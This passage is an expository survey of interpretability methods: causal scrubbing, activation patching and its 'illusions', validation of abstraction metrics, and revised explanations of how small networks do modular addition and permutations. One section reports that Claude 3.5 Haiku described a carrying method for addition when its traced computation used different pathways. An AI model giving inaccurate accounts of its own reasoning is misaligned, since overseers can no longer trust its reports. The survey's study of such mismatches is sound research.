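The claim that *s* stores a copy of *a* fails this definition, and we can show this without a swap. The inputs 0 1 0 and 1 0 1 both give *s* = 1, but *a* is 0 in the first and 1 in the second, so no rule can translate *s* into *a*.

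The definition does allow harmless omissions. Suppose the network stored *a* and *b* in two separate units and added both to *c* in the next step. An explanation with a single variable for the number of ones in the pair would still be a correct abstraction, because it would omit only which of the two units is on, and nothing later in the network depends on that.

### Causal scrubbing

An explanation also implies that certain changes should make no difference. *Causal scrubbing*, a method that Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research introduced in 2022, makes many of those changes at once. It replaces activations with activations from randomly chosen inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent, then checks how well the network still performs.

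If the unit holding *s* stored a copy of *a*, the observer could replace *s* with its value from any input that has the same *a* without changing the output. The observer could also take *c* from any input, because *c* is supposed to be irrelevant. Making both replacements at random on the four familiar inputs gives the wrong output a quarter of the time.

To interpret such a number, researchers compare it with the unmodified network and with a baseline in which outputs are paired with unrelated inputs:

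loss recovered = (baseline loss − scrubbed loss) / (baseline loss − original loss)

*Loss* is any measure of how wrong the outputs are. With the error rate as the loss, the baseline scores ½, the original network scores 0 and the scrubbed network scores ¼, so the explanation recovers 50 percent.

Chan and colleagues applied the method to induction heads in a two-layer language model. In the standard account, which Barez and colleagues summarise, an earlier head writes information about each word into the next position, and the induction heads use that information to find the word to copy. A first hypothesis based on this account recovered only about a third of the loss. A more general hypothesis, which let the induction heads use information from more paths through the network, recovered most of it. The standard account included real parts of the mechanism but left out others that mattered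 in this model.

Loss recovered is an average, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. Suppose a network answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and scrubbing makes ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right. The scrubbed network still gets 80 right, so the explanation scores 100 percent, although it fails to reproduce the network's behaviour on 20 questions. Researchers can catch this by comparing the two networks' answers to each question.

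Average ablation effects have the same weakness. A component that raises the score by 2 on half the inputs and lowers it by 2 on the rest has an average effect of zero, even though it changes the score on every input. Barez and colleagues suggest also reporting *coverage*, the share of inputs on which the effect is large in either direction. This component's coverage would be 100 percent.

### Patches that wake a dormant pathway

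Networks often store information in patterns across many units, so patching one unit at a time can miss it. Researchers also patch *subspaces*. The simplest subspace is a single direction, which corresponds to a weighted sum of units. The patch moves the activations along that direction until the sum matches its value in the source run. Researchers can search for a direction that, when patched, produces the effect an explanation predicts.

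In 2023, Makelov and colleagues warned that a patch of this kind can succeed by activating a pathway that is normally dormant. Their illustration is a tiny network that copies its input *x*. Its three hidden units hold *x*, 0 and *x*, and the output is

0 × (first unit) + 2 × (second unit) + 1 × (third unit)

Only the third unit carries the input to the output. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output, while the second could affect the output but is always 0.

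We can now patch the direction that weights the first two units equally, from a run with *x* = 5 into a run with *x* = 1. The patch raises the sum of those units from 1 to 5 by adding 2 to each, so the hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch worked only because it switched on the second unit, which no input switches on, but the result makes it look as though this direction carried the input.

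Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion", and their main argument is about the test that Makelov and colleagues used to identify one. The test splits a direction into a part that affects the next layer and a part that doesn't. If patching the first part alone has a much smaller effect than patching the whole direction, the result counts as an illusion.

Wu and colleagues apply this test to the third unit, which both sides agree carries the input. When they patch the whole unit, the output rises from 1 to 5. When they patch only the part that affects the next layer, the output rises from 1 to 1.8, which is 20 percent of the full effect. A sound explanation therefore meets the definition of an illusion. The same calculation gives 40 percent for the direction that works through the dormant unit, so the misleading direction scores higher than the sound one.

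This argument, however, depends on whether each part is rescaled to a standard length. Wu and colleagues mention that the original implementation does this, and they say that it would make the apparent illusion larger. But in this example, the patch after rescaling changes the output to 5 for both directions, so the test flags neither. The toy network therefore shows a flaw in the written definition but provides little evidence about the implemented test.

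The activations that inputs produce usually vary in some directions that the next layer ignores, and Wu and colleagues see no reason why a good representation should avoid those directions. They would count a patch that relies on them as a discovery about how the network represents information. It is also not enough to object that the patch creates an unnatural state, because patching only the third unit gives (1, 0, 5), which no input produces either.

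I think the warning still holds despite these objections, because a patch can show that a direction can control the output without showing that the network ordinarily uses it. An ablation distinguishes these two cases in the toy network. Setting the second unit to 0 never changes an ordinary run, while setting the third to 0 always reduces the output to 0.

The evidence from real models is harder to judge. Makelov and colleagues looked in GPT-2 for a direction that encodes which of the two names comes first. The directions they found in one type of layer had an IIA of at most 4.2 percent, although the model does the task correctly 91.6 percent of the time. Wu and colleagues consider this a failure to find any relevant structure, and cite IIA values of around 85 percent from their own work on another language model, Alpaca.

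Makelov and colleagues had instead measured how much a patch reduced the logit difference between the two names. This score can differ widely from IIA. For example, a patch that cuts the difference from 3 to 0.5 removes most of it, but the model still predicts the same name, so the patch fails under IIA.

### Testing the tests

Disputes like this are hard to settle on language models, where nobody knows the right explanation in advance. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) used systems whose correct high-level explanations are known, including simulated gas particles described by the gas law, the MOS 6502 processor described by its logic gates, and a transformer compiled from a short program. They also wrote incorrect explanations for each system and tested more than thirty metrics on whether they could tell the correct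 explanations from the incorrect ones.

Metrics based on causal abstraction did best overall. Many of the other metrics only compare outputs or check whether a quantity can be read from the system's internal state.

Méloux and colleagues also built six small cases in which a wrong explanation fits ordinary observations. They compared IIA with their own metric, the *causal abstraction error*. To compute it, they set variables in the explanation to random values, set the matching parts of the system accordingly, and measure how far the results differ. In the full version, they sometimes also randomly change parts that the explanation leaves out.

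| What the explanation gets wrong | IIA | Causal abstraction error, omitted parts left alone | Causal abstraction error, omitted parts also changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out a resource that affects the outcome | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| Leaves out a backup path to the output | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| Gives a wrong intermediate value and corrects for it later | Missed | Detected | Detected |
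| Says *x* affects *y* through *m*, when it affects each separately | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| Is wrong about an intermediate value that no input produces | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| Says *x* affects *m* and *y* separately, when it affects *y* through *m* | Missed | Detected | Detected |

The first two rows give strong reasons to test components that are assumed to be irrelevant in an explanation. In the second row, the true output is *m* OR (*a* XOR *b*), where XOR gives 1 if exactly one of its inputs is 1. According to the explanation, only *m* matters. As long as *a* and *b* are equal, the backup path through them outputs 0, and no intervention on *m* can reveal it. The three-bit observer could use the same kind of test. Changing *c* alone, while leaving *s* at its normal value, changes the output on two of the four familiar inputs.

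The other rows are less damaging to IIA than they look. In the third, the system computes *m* = 2*x* and then *z* = *m* + 3, while the explanation has *m* = 3*x* and *z* = ⅔*m* + 3. Every swap of *m* gives the same *z* in both. But the explanation would be right if its *m* stood for 1.5 times the stored number, so the mistake may be only a wrong choice of units. The last row is puzzling, because swapping *m* should change *y* in the system but not in the explanation. IIA's poor result may come from how Méloux and colleagues implemented it.

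Random changes to omitted parts can also make a correct explanation look worse, because they can push a system into states that it never reaches by itself. Méloux and colleagues saw this in the case with the unused intermediate value, where the full metric needed more interventions to separate the right explanation from the wrong one. As with the dormant unit in the toy network, leaving out the hidden backup path is harmless for predicting ordinary behaviour if *a* and *b* never differ in practice, but it becomes an error once an unusual input makes them differ.

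These systems are far simpler than a language model, and the same group designed both the six cases and the metric that passed them all. The researchers matched each system's parts to the explanation's variables by hand, so the results are little evidence of how well the metric works when that match still has to be found.

### How many interventions are enough?

For most of these systems, about 30 random interventions were enough to detect a wrong explanation, but rare errors took more. Méloux and colleagues compiled transformers that rank the numbers in a sequence, and tested an explanation that fails only when the smallest number comes first. This has a 1/*n* chance of happening in a sequence of length *n*. The number of interventions needed rose in proportion to *n*, and depended on how rare the error was rather than on the complexity of the transformer. If an explanation fails on 1 percent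 of inputs, about 300 random tests give a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure, but if it fails on one input in a million, the same chance requires about three million tests.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) also depends on the kind of intervention. Asiaee trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and compressed a layer of 512 units into 256, treating the smaller network as an explanation of the larger. The two networks agreed 98.4 percent of the time when each of the 256 values had a 10 percent chance of being swapped with its value from another image, but only 55.9 percent of the time when the chance was 50 percent. Neither figure is the network's true score, so IIA means little unless researchers also report how they chose their swaps.

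Once researchers have made that choice, the remaining uncertainty is statistical. A standard formula shows that 738 random interventions are enough to estimate a score to within 5 percentage points with 95 percent confidence, and 18,445 are enough for 1 point. But the formula assumes that researchers decide on the number beforehand. Many check the results as they come in and stop when the score seems good, which makes scores that are high by chance more likely to be published.

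Asiaee's remedy is a *confidence sequence*, a range that researchers recalculate after every intervention. With 95 percent probability, all of these ranges contain the true score, so the guarantee still holds if researchers stop early. The simplest version requires many interventions because it allows for results that vary as much as possible. A version that adapts to the actual variation reduced the number of interventions by a factor of 10 to 30 in Asiaee's experiments. For the compressed digit network, 93 interventions were enough to confirm at least 90 percent agreement, compared with 1,219 for the simplest version.

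The method also lets researchers concentrate on interventions that seem likely to expose failures, then give those results less weight so that the estimate still applies to the original mix of interventions.

Choosing the best result from many candidates can also create false confidence. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads. If a researcher tests all of them and accepts a 5 percent risk of a false finding for each, about seven heads will seem important by chance even if none are. A simple correction is to divide the accepted risk by the number of heads.

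Asiaee stresses that these guarantees apply to a score, not to the choice of score. In the GPT-2 experiments, the circuit with three heads passed a threshold of 95 percent recovery after 840 interventions, and the circuit with 13 heads passed it after 357. More interventions would give a more precise estimate of each circuit's recovery, but they would not show which heads had produced the information that the patch copied in.

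## How have explanations of arithmetic in networks been revised?

Researchers have tested many explanations on small networks that learn *modular addition*, which adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after division by a fixed number *p*. On a clock, for example, three hours after 10 is 1, because 13 leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 12. The task suits this work because the networks reach perfect accuracy and researchers can run every possible input. Even so, explanations of how these networks add have needed several revisions.

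### The clock

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. After training on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs, it got nearly all the others right. They concluded that it adds by rotating around a circle, a method later called the *clock* algorithm.

The network first places each number *a* on a circle at the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/*p* and the whole number *k* is the *frequency*. It stores the angle as a cosine and a sine. It then combines the two inputs by multiplication, as in

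cos *w*(*a* + *b*) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb*

and the matching formula for the sine. Finally, it gives each possible answer *c* a score, or logit, of cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*), which is largest when *c* is the right answer.

With a single frequency, the right answer scores 1 and the best wrong answer scores 0.998, so a very small error could put the wrong answer ahead. The network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added their scores. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6, because an answer that scores well at one frequency usually scores badly at others.

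The evidence for this account was good. A sum of the five predicted terms explained 95 percent of the variance in the logits. Nanda and colleagues also found that removing any of the five frequencies from the logits made the network perform much worse, while removing everything else reduced its loss by 70 percent. So most of what the explanation left out seems to have been noise.

The explanation also helped account for *grokking*, in which networks learning this task first memorise their examples and only much later, suddenly, start to get new ones right. Nanda and colleagues tested how well the network did at different points in training when it could use only its five final frequencies. The clock had formed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the training data, while accuracy on new pairs stayed low. Accuracy then rose when the network lost its memorised answers. Test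 accuracy was too coarse a measure to show the gradual change.

*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometry in an image-generating model that had learned to add numbers shown as pictures.

### The pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues found that a small change to a network can lead it to learn a different algorithm. They trained two transformers to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, and the other gave every position the same weight, so its later layers received only the average of the two inputs. Both networks were perfectly accurate and placed numbers on circles, but the second did not use the clock algorithm.

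The network instead used the point halfway between the two numbers. On a clock face, 1 and 3 add up to 4, and the point halfway between them lies towards 2 o'clock. The same is true of 12 and 4, since sums are taken modulo 12. The numbers 6 and 10 also add up to 4, but their halfway point lies towards 8 o'clock, directly opposite. All pairs with the same sum have their halfway points on one line through the centre. The lines for different sums divide the circle into slices, which is why the method is called *pizza*. Doubling the angle of the halfway point gives the answer, since 2 o'clock and 8 o'clock both become 4 o'clock.

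The method fails when two numbers are opposite each other. The halfway point between 5 and 11 is the centre of the clock, and so is the one between 4 and 10, although the sums differ. The formula for the logits shows this weakness:

|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)

The first factor is the distance from the centre to the halfway point. With *p* = 59 and *k* = 1, this distance is 1 when *a* and *b* are equal and about 0.027 when they differ by 29. The second factor is the clock's formula.

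An average over all inputs can hide this difference. Even if a network followed the pizza formula exactly, the clock formula would explain about 80 percent of the variance in its logits. Zhong and colleagues therefore looked for measurements that should differ between the two algorithms.

| Measurement | Network with ordinary attention | Network with constant attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 33% | 99% |
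| Distance irrelevance | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| Accuracy with only the three main circles kept | 100% | 91.4% |

*Gradient symmetricity* compares the effects on a logit of slightly changing each number's position on the circle. The effects are the same in the pizza, which uses only the average of the two positions, but usually differ in the clock, which multiplies them. This was a weak test for the network with constant attention, because its design already forces it to use the average.

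*Distance irrelevance* is more informative. It compares how much the logits of correct answers vary among pairs with the same *a* − *b* with how much they vary overall. A value near 0 means that *a* − *b* explains nearly all the variation, as the pizza formula predicts. Zhong and colleagues treated it as decisive when the two measures conflicted.

They also removed all but one circle from the constant-attention network. Its accuracy fell to 33 percent, and it failed at particular values of *a* − *b*. The pizza formula explained 99 percent of the variance in the remaining logits, compared with 75 percent for the clock formula.

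Networks with intermediate levels of attention mostly used one algorithm or the other. As attention increased, networks switched from the pizza to the clock, and wider networks switched at a higher level. Some may combine the two, with a clock on one circle and a pizza on another. But the two algorithms do not cover most of the networks that Zhong and colleagues trained, because only about a third of the one-layer transformers placed numbers on circles at all, and fewer of the deeper ones did.

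### Pizza networks with clock-like outputs

A year later, *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) re-examined constant-attention networks. The clock formula explained 98 percent of the variance in the full logits and the pizza formula only 86 percent, an odd result that, taken alone, would classify the networks as clocks.

The explanation lies in a second set of circles, on which each number is at twice its usual angle. Numbers that are opposite each other on the main circle are at the same point on the second one, so the second circle works best exactly where the main one fails. It adds a positive multiple of

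−cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)) × cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)

to the logits. Zhong and colleagues had already found these circles but thought they played no significant role in the final predictions, because on their own they gave only 16.7 percent accuracy. But a circle that does badly alone can still correct the errors of another, and these circles change the logits a great deal.

The table shows how well they could work, giving the logit of the right answer for *p* = 59 and *k* = 1. The last column adds 0.42 times the correction, the amount that best cancels the variation in the pizza's first factor.

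| *a* − *b* | Clock | Pizza | Pizza with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| 29 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.45 |

The corrected logits are smaller than the clock's but almost as even, and the clock formula fits them because of that evenness. With this amount of correction, the clock formula would explain about 99 percent of the variance. Yip and colleagues confirmed that the pizza algorithm was still present. They split each neuron's response into two parts and kept only the part that carries out the pizza algorithm. The pizza formula then explained 99 percent of the variance and the clock formula 85 percent.

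The 95 percent that Nanda and colleagues reported therefore isn't enough to establish that their network uses the clock algorithm. It is too high for the plain pizza algorithm, but a corrected pizza could reach it. The case for a clock depends more on the network's attention, which varies with the inputs as multiplication requires, and on the low gradient symmetricity of the similar network that Zhong and colleagues trained.

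### Permutations

Modular addition is an example of a mathematical *group*, roughly a set of operations that can each be undone and that combine to give other operations in the set. Another example is the group of *permutations* of five objects, the 120 ways to rearrange them. The order in which two permutations are done usually affects the result. Researchers hoped that an explanation of addition would extend to other groups.

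Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed such an extension. A *representation* of a group assigns a square matrix to each operation, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined operation. For modular addition, the matrices can be rotations, whose entries are the cosines and sines of the clock. The proposed algorithm has three steps:

1. Look up the matrices for the inputs *a* and *b*.
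2. Multiply them to get the matrix for *ab*, the combined operation.
3. Multiply the result by the matrix that undoes a possible answer *c*, and add up the diagonal entries of the product. This sum, the *trace*, is largest when *c* is right.

The network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely seemed to use two representations of the permutations. One is +1 for permutations that take an even number of swaps and −1 for those that take an odd number. The other uses four-by-four matrices. Together, their traces explained 84.8 percent of the variance in the logits. Removing the part of the neurons' activity that matched the four-by-four matrix for *ab* raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, worse than random guessing. Replacing the neurons' activity with the exact matrix entries lowered the loss by 70 percent.

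Chughtai and colleagues found similar evidence in networks trained on seven groups. The networks used different representations, and different numbers of them, depending on their random initialization. They called this *weak universality*, meaning that the general method is the same but the details differ.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained networks in the same way on permutations of five and six objects but came to a different conclusion. They noticed that many neurons received only a few distinct values from each input. These values sorted the permutations into *cosets*, equal-sized sets that are each made by combining every member of a smaller group with one fixed permutation. For example, the 24 permutations of five objects that move the object in position 1 to position 5 form a coset.

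A neuron can use cosets to test whether two permutations together move an object from position 1 to position 5. The first permutation moves the object from position 1 to some position *i*. The second moves an object to position 5 from some position *j*. The combination works only if *i* and *j* are the same. In an example by Stander and colleagues, the neuron adds two numbers:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
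|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution of the first permutation, by *i* | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Contribution of the second permutation, by *j* | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The sum is zero exactly when *i* = *j*, but the neuron also outputs zero when the sum is negative. Its output is therefore zero in 15 of the 25 cases, and only five of those are matches. A second neuron with the signs reversed responds to the other ten mismatches. With similar neurons for every pair of positions, the network can compute where each object ends up without multiplying matrices.

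### Telling the two explanations apart

The two explanations predict almost the same logits. The trace of a permutation's four-by-four matrix is the number of objects the permutation leaves in place, minus 1. In the representation explanation, an answer's score is therefore the number of objects that *c* and *ab* put in the same position, minus 1. In the coset explanation, the network in effect counts those objects directly. The right answer scores 4 in the representation explanation and 5 in the coset explanation, while an answer with two objects swapped scores 2 and 3, respectively. Adding 1 to every score doesn't change which is highest, so the good fit that Chughtai and colleagues found supports both explanations.

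Stander and colleagues tested theirs with interventions on 128 networks trained on permutations of five objects.

| Intervention | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 99.99% |
| Exchange the lookup tables for the two inputs | 1% |
| Reverse the signs of both inputs | 100% |
| Reverse the sign of one input | 0% |
| Replace each neuron's response with the absolute value of its sum | 100% |

These results fit the coset explanation, but most of them are weak evidence against matrix multiplication. Reversing the signs of both matrices does not change their product, and reversing only one reverses the product's sign, which would give the right answer the lowest score.

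The last intervention also reduced the loss from about 2 × 10<sup>−6</sup> to 4 × 10<sup>−13</sup>. Stander and colleagues say that the representation explanation does not predict this, but it probably should. A neuron's ordinary response equals half its sum plus half the sum's absolute value. The first half adds a term that depends on one permutation to a term that depends on the other, so it carries no information about how they combine. Using the absolute value alone removes that half and doubles the useful one. Doubling the gaps between logits would by itself roughly square such a small loss, reducing it to 4 × 10<sup>−12</sup>.

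The neurons' behavior on cosets is better evidence. Chughtai and colleagues had no reason to expect neurons to take nearly constant values on cosets, yet more than 99 percent of neurons concentrated on them to some degree, most of them very strongly. Removing the neurons that did not concentrate left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 networks. Neurons that responded to the same coset also had similar effects on the output, with an average correlation of 81 percent. The correlation was near zero for neurons that used different but closely related subgroups, although they often shared a representation.

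Stander and colleagues found no sign of matrix multiplication, except in the one-dimensional representation, where each matrix is a single number. Chughtai and colleagues had recovered the matrix for *ab* almost exactly from a weighted sum of neuron activations. Their result shows that the activations contained this information, but not that the network computed it by multiplying matrices.

### Scoring an explanation by proof

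Compact proofs, which Gross and colleagues introduced in 2024, are a stricter way to compare explanations. A good explanation should make it possible to prove a lower bound close to the network's true accuracy, with much less computation than running every input (14,400 pairs for permutations of five objects). Both vague and wrong explanations do worse on this test, because the proof has to cover whatever the explanation leaves unspecified.

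Yip and colleagues used the approach to find out what was missing from the pizza explanation. Zhong and colleagues had checked that the network doubles the angle of the halfway point by running every input, but had not explained how its neurons do it in a way that would make this unnecessary. Yip and colleagues found that the neurons approximate an integral:

∫ ReLU[cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2 + φ)] cos(*wc* + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)

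ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and φ runs once around the circle. Each neuron gives the height of the curve at one value of φ, and the network adds up the resulting rectangles to estimate the area under the curve.

The actual error of this approximation was between 3 and 5 percent. The upper bound that Yip and colleagues could prove without running all the inputs was between 48 and 70 percent, compared with an error of 100 percent for a network that always outputs zero. The bound is much higher than the actual error mainly because errors in neighbouring rectangles partly cancel, which the proof cannot take into account. The neurons matched the explanation's pattern of frequencies perfectly in 100 of 151 networks, so the solution it describes is common but not universal.

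Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi and colleagues compared the representation and coset explanations for permutations in *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024). They could not get a useful accuracy guarantee from either explanation alone, and then developed a more complete one that draws on both. With it, they could guarantee at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 percent of the networks they trained, and computing the guarantee was about three times faster than running every input.

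The earlier explanations could still be partly right. An explanation can include real parts of a mechanism but too little detail about their sizes and connections to support a proof. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues may also have missed a better proof. But the result shows that neither explanation was as complete as its good fit suggested, and more than half of the networks still had no strong guarantee under the new one.

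### One template for several algorithms

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock, pizza and coset explanations all describe versions of one algorithm. They start from the *Chinese remainder theorem*: a number's remainders for suitable smaller divisors determine its remainder for their product. For example, a number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 must be 10. Each remainder narrows the answer down to a coset, and only one number in that range is in both cosets.

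Exact cosets exist only when the modulus has smaller factors. Modulo 66, a neuron with frequency 11 responds identically to all numbers with the same remainder after division by 6. Modulo 67, which is prime, no two numbers get exactly the same response, but some get similar ones. McCracken and colleagues call a set of numbers with similar responses an *approximate coset*. In their account, neurons at each frequency narrow the answer down to approximate cosets, and the network combines several frequencies to identify the answer.

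This account predicts that the number of frequencies should grow only with the logarithm of the modulus *n*. For *m* frequencies chosen at random, they prove that the right answer beats every wrong one by more than δ*m*, with probability at least ρ, if

*m* > [2 ln *n* − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)] / [ln(π/δ) − 1]

For *n* = 113, four frequencies are enough to give an even chance that the right answer's score exceeds every other score by more than a tenth of its own value. Nanda and colleagues' network had five. In experiments with many moduli, the number of frequencies did grow logarithmically with the modulus in clocks, pizzas and simpler networks without attention.

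McCracken and colleagues also replaced neurons in networks of one to four layers with simple waves, usually without losing accuracy. In deeper transformers, the later layers needed more complicated waves. In arithmetic modulo 66, the networks tended to use frequencies that give exact cosets, which supports the comparison with the Chinese remainder theorem.

However, the definition is so broad that almost any neuron that follows a single wave and outputs zero for negative inputs is active on an approximate coset. Finding approximate cosets therefore adds little to the earlier finding that neurons follow waves. The logarithmic growth and the preference for exact cosets are better evidence.

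The clock and the pizza are still different mechanisms even though they share a template. They combine their inputs differently, and a plain pizza fails on opposite numbers. The template is a higher-level explanation that leaves out this difference, much as "outputs the majority" leaves out whether a device counts ones or checks pairs. It may be the right level for predicting how many frequencies a network needs, but not for predicting which pairs of inputs the network will get wrong if someone damages one circle.

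McCracken and colleagues conjecture that networks trained on any group will use exact or approximate cosets. They have not tested groups between the extremes of modular addition and permutations. They do not know why networks without an adjustable lookup table or extra layers learn about *n*/2 frequencies instead of a few.

### Multiplication in the right coordinates

Networks can also learn to multiply modulo *p*, but their method at first seemed much messier. When researchers broke the networks' activity down into the waves that had explained addition, they found nearly all frequencies instead of a few. This suggested that multiplication needs a different, less interpretable algorithm.

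*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that the mess came from the choice of waves. Ordinary logarithms turn multiplication into addition, and *discrete logarithms* do the same for remainders. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 run through all the nonzero remainders:

| Discrete logarithm | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power of 3, modulo 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

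Numbers can be multiplied modulo 7 by adding their logarithms. In base 3, the logarithms of 2 and 6 are 2 and 3, which add to 5. The number with logarithm 5 is also 5, the remainder when 2 × 6 = 12 is divided by 7. The logarithms add modulo 6, one less than 7. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) points out that multiplication of nonzero numbers modulo 113 similarly has the structure of addition modulo 112. Zero has no logarithm, so a network has to treat it separately.

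When *The Discrete-Log Clock* replaced the ordinary waves with waves in the discrete logarithm, only a few frequencies remained and the neurons fell into clear groups. The network seems to look up the logarithms, add them the way hours are added on a clock, and convert the sum back.

This was hard to see because, by a standard result in number theory, a single wave in the discrete logarithm, written with complex numbers, contains every nonzero ordinary frequency in equal amounts. The usual analysis would therefore make even the simplest mechanism for multiplication look as complicated as possible. The earlier measurements were correct, but they showed only that the mechanism was not simple in one set of coordinates. Similarly, Kepler's ellipse is a simple curve, but writing it as a sum of circular motions takes many terms.

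The new description is a better starting point, but a short list of frequencies does not prove that the network uses them in the way described. Earlier work on addition in networks suggests further tests, such as checking whether the network combines the logarithms with the "clock" or the "pizza" algorithm, since the list of frequencies would look similar in both cases.

### A language model's account of its own arithmetic

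Each of these networks learned only one operation. Large language models learn arithmetic and much else from text, and they can also describe how they did a calculation. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) compared one such description with the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The researchers traced how the model added 36 and 59. They found two pathways working in parallel. One estimated the sum, and the other worked out its last digit from the last digits of the inputs, since 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. If the estimate is between 90 and 100, the closest number ending in 5 is 95. But when asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools of adding 6 and 9, writing down 5 and carrying the 1.

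Carrying is a correct way to add 36 and 59, and it gives the right answer to every other addition problem too, so checking more correct answers would never show that the model uses a different method. Mistakes could be more useful, because the two methods can fail differently. On 31 + 52, a model that combines the last digit with a poor estimate of the sum could answer 73 or 93, but a person could not be wrong by ten through a carrying mistake, because there is nothing to carry.

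The mismatch probably arises because the model learned to add and to explain addition separately. Its training text contains many explanations of carrying, so it can write one when asked. But the text does not describe how to add inside a transformer, and training shaped the model's own method of adding only by rewarding correct predictions.

The traced pathways are a simplified account of a much larger network. They describe how the model handled one short sum, and it may use a different process for longer sums or for sums it works out step by step in writing. The last-digit pathway performs addition modulo 10, but this doesn't establish whether it uses the clock algorithm, the pizza algorithm or a memorised table of digit pairs.

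## Can different explanations pass the same tests?

Researchers proposed two explanations of the permutation networks, one based on matrices and the other on cosets. Both fitted the networks' outputs almost perfectly, but new kinds of evidence later favoured one of them. Sometimes several explanations pass the accepted tests, however often researchers repeat them. This is called *non-identifiability*, a term from statistics.

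Suppose a clinic gives all its patients the same two drugs for high blood pressure, and their average reading falls by 12 points. If the effects add up, the first drug lowers the reading by *a* and the second by *b*, with *a* + *b* = 12. The records fit *a* = 10 and *b* = 2 exactly as well as *a* = 3 and *b* = 9. A million more patients would make the estimate of the total more precise but would not show how much each drug contributed. To find *a* and *b* separately, the clinic would have to give some patients only one drug.

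### Counting explanations of a tiny network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual tests identify a single explanation of a neural network. They trained networks small enough to list the candidate explanations and test each one. Their main example has two hidden layers of three units each and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

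Méloux and colleagues searched in two ways, both common in interpretability research. First, they ran every possible circuit as a separate network, kept those that computed XOR perfectly, and labelled each unit with a logic gate that matched its activations. Second, they started from algorithms. A program can compute XOR as "*a* or *b*, but not both" or as "*a* without *b*, or *b* without *a*", and these have different intermediate steps. They took two such algorithms and, for each, looked for groups of units where every interchange intervention had the effect the algorithm predicted.

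| Question | Answer for the XOR network |
|---|---|
| How many circuits compute XOR by themselves? | 85 |
| How many sets of gate labels fit one circuit? | 536 on average |
| How many of the two algorithms match the network perfectly? | Both |
| In how many places do they match it? | 159 in total |

Several labels can fit one unit's activations on every input. For example, a unit that adds two bits has an activation of 0, 1 or 2. It is an OR gate if 1 and 2 both count as "true", and an AND gate if only 2 does.

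An interchange intervention could help choose between them. Copying the unit's activation from a run on 0 1 into a run on 1 1 lowers it from 2 to 1. This should make no difference to the rest of the network if the unit serves as an OR gate, but it should switch the gate off if the unit serves as an AND gate. Méloux and colleagues did not test the gate labels this way, and many of the roughly 45,500 labelled circuits might have failed the test. The 159 matches from the other search had already passed such interventions.

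Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of places where an algorithm matched rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one labelled circuit, and fewer than 2 percent had exactly one match. The circuit counts are too low because the search skipped circuits that used more than about 70 percent of the network.

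Networks that had to compute several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates, so a tiny network with one easy task may exaggerate the problem. But the problem remained in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

These totals overstate how much the explanations conflict. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places in a network as two incompatible explanations, although a network with redundant parts may run it in both. Preferring the simplest explanation did not single out one candidate in their experiments, and it could also pick the wrong one, since the real mechanism may well use one more unit than a false one.

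### When the map does the work

To test an algorithm as an explanation of a network, researchers need a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. The map may first convert a layer's activations into new values. A *linear* map does this with weighted sums, like rotating the axes of a graph. Researchers then swap the new values between inputs instead of the original activations, and train the map so that the outcomes match the algorithm's predictions.

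Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, a perfect match exists between any algorithm for a task and any network that meets five assumptions:

- The possible inputs form a list, which may be infinite. This is true of texts and digital images.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
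- In every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The network is large enough to hold the algorithm's steps in the right order, with at least one spare unit in each layer.
- The network gives the correct output on every input.

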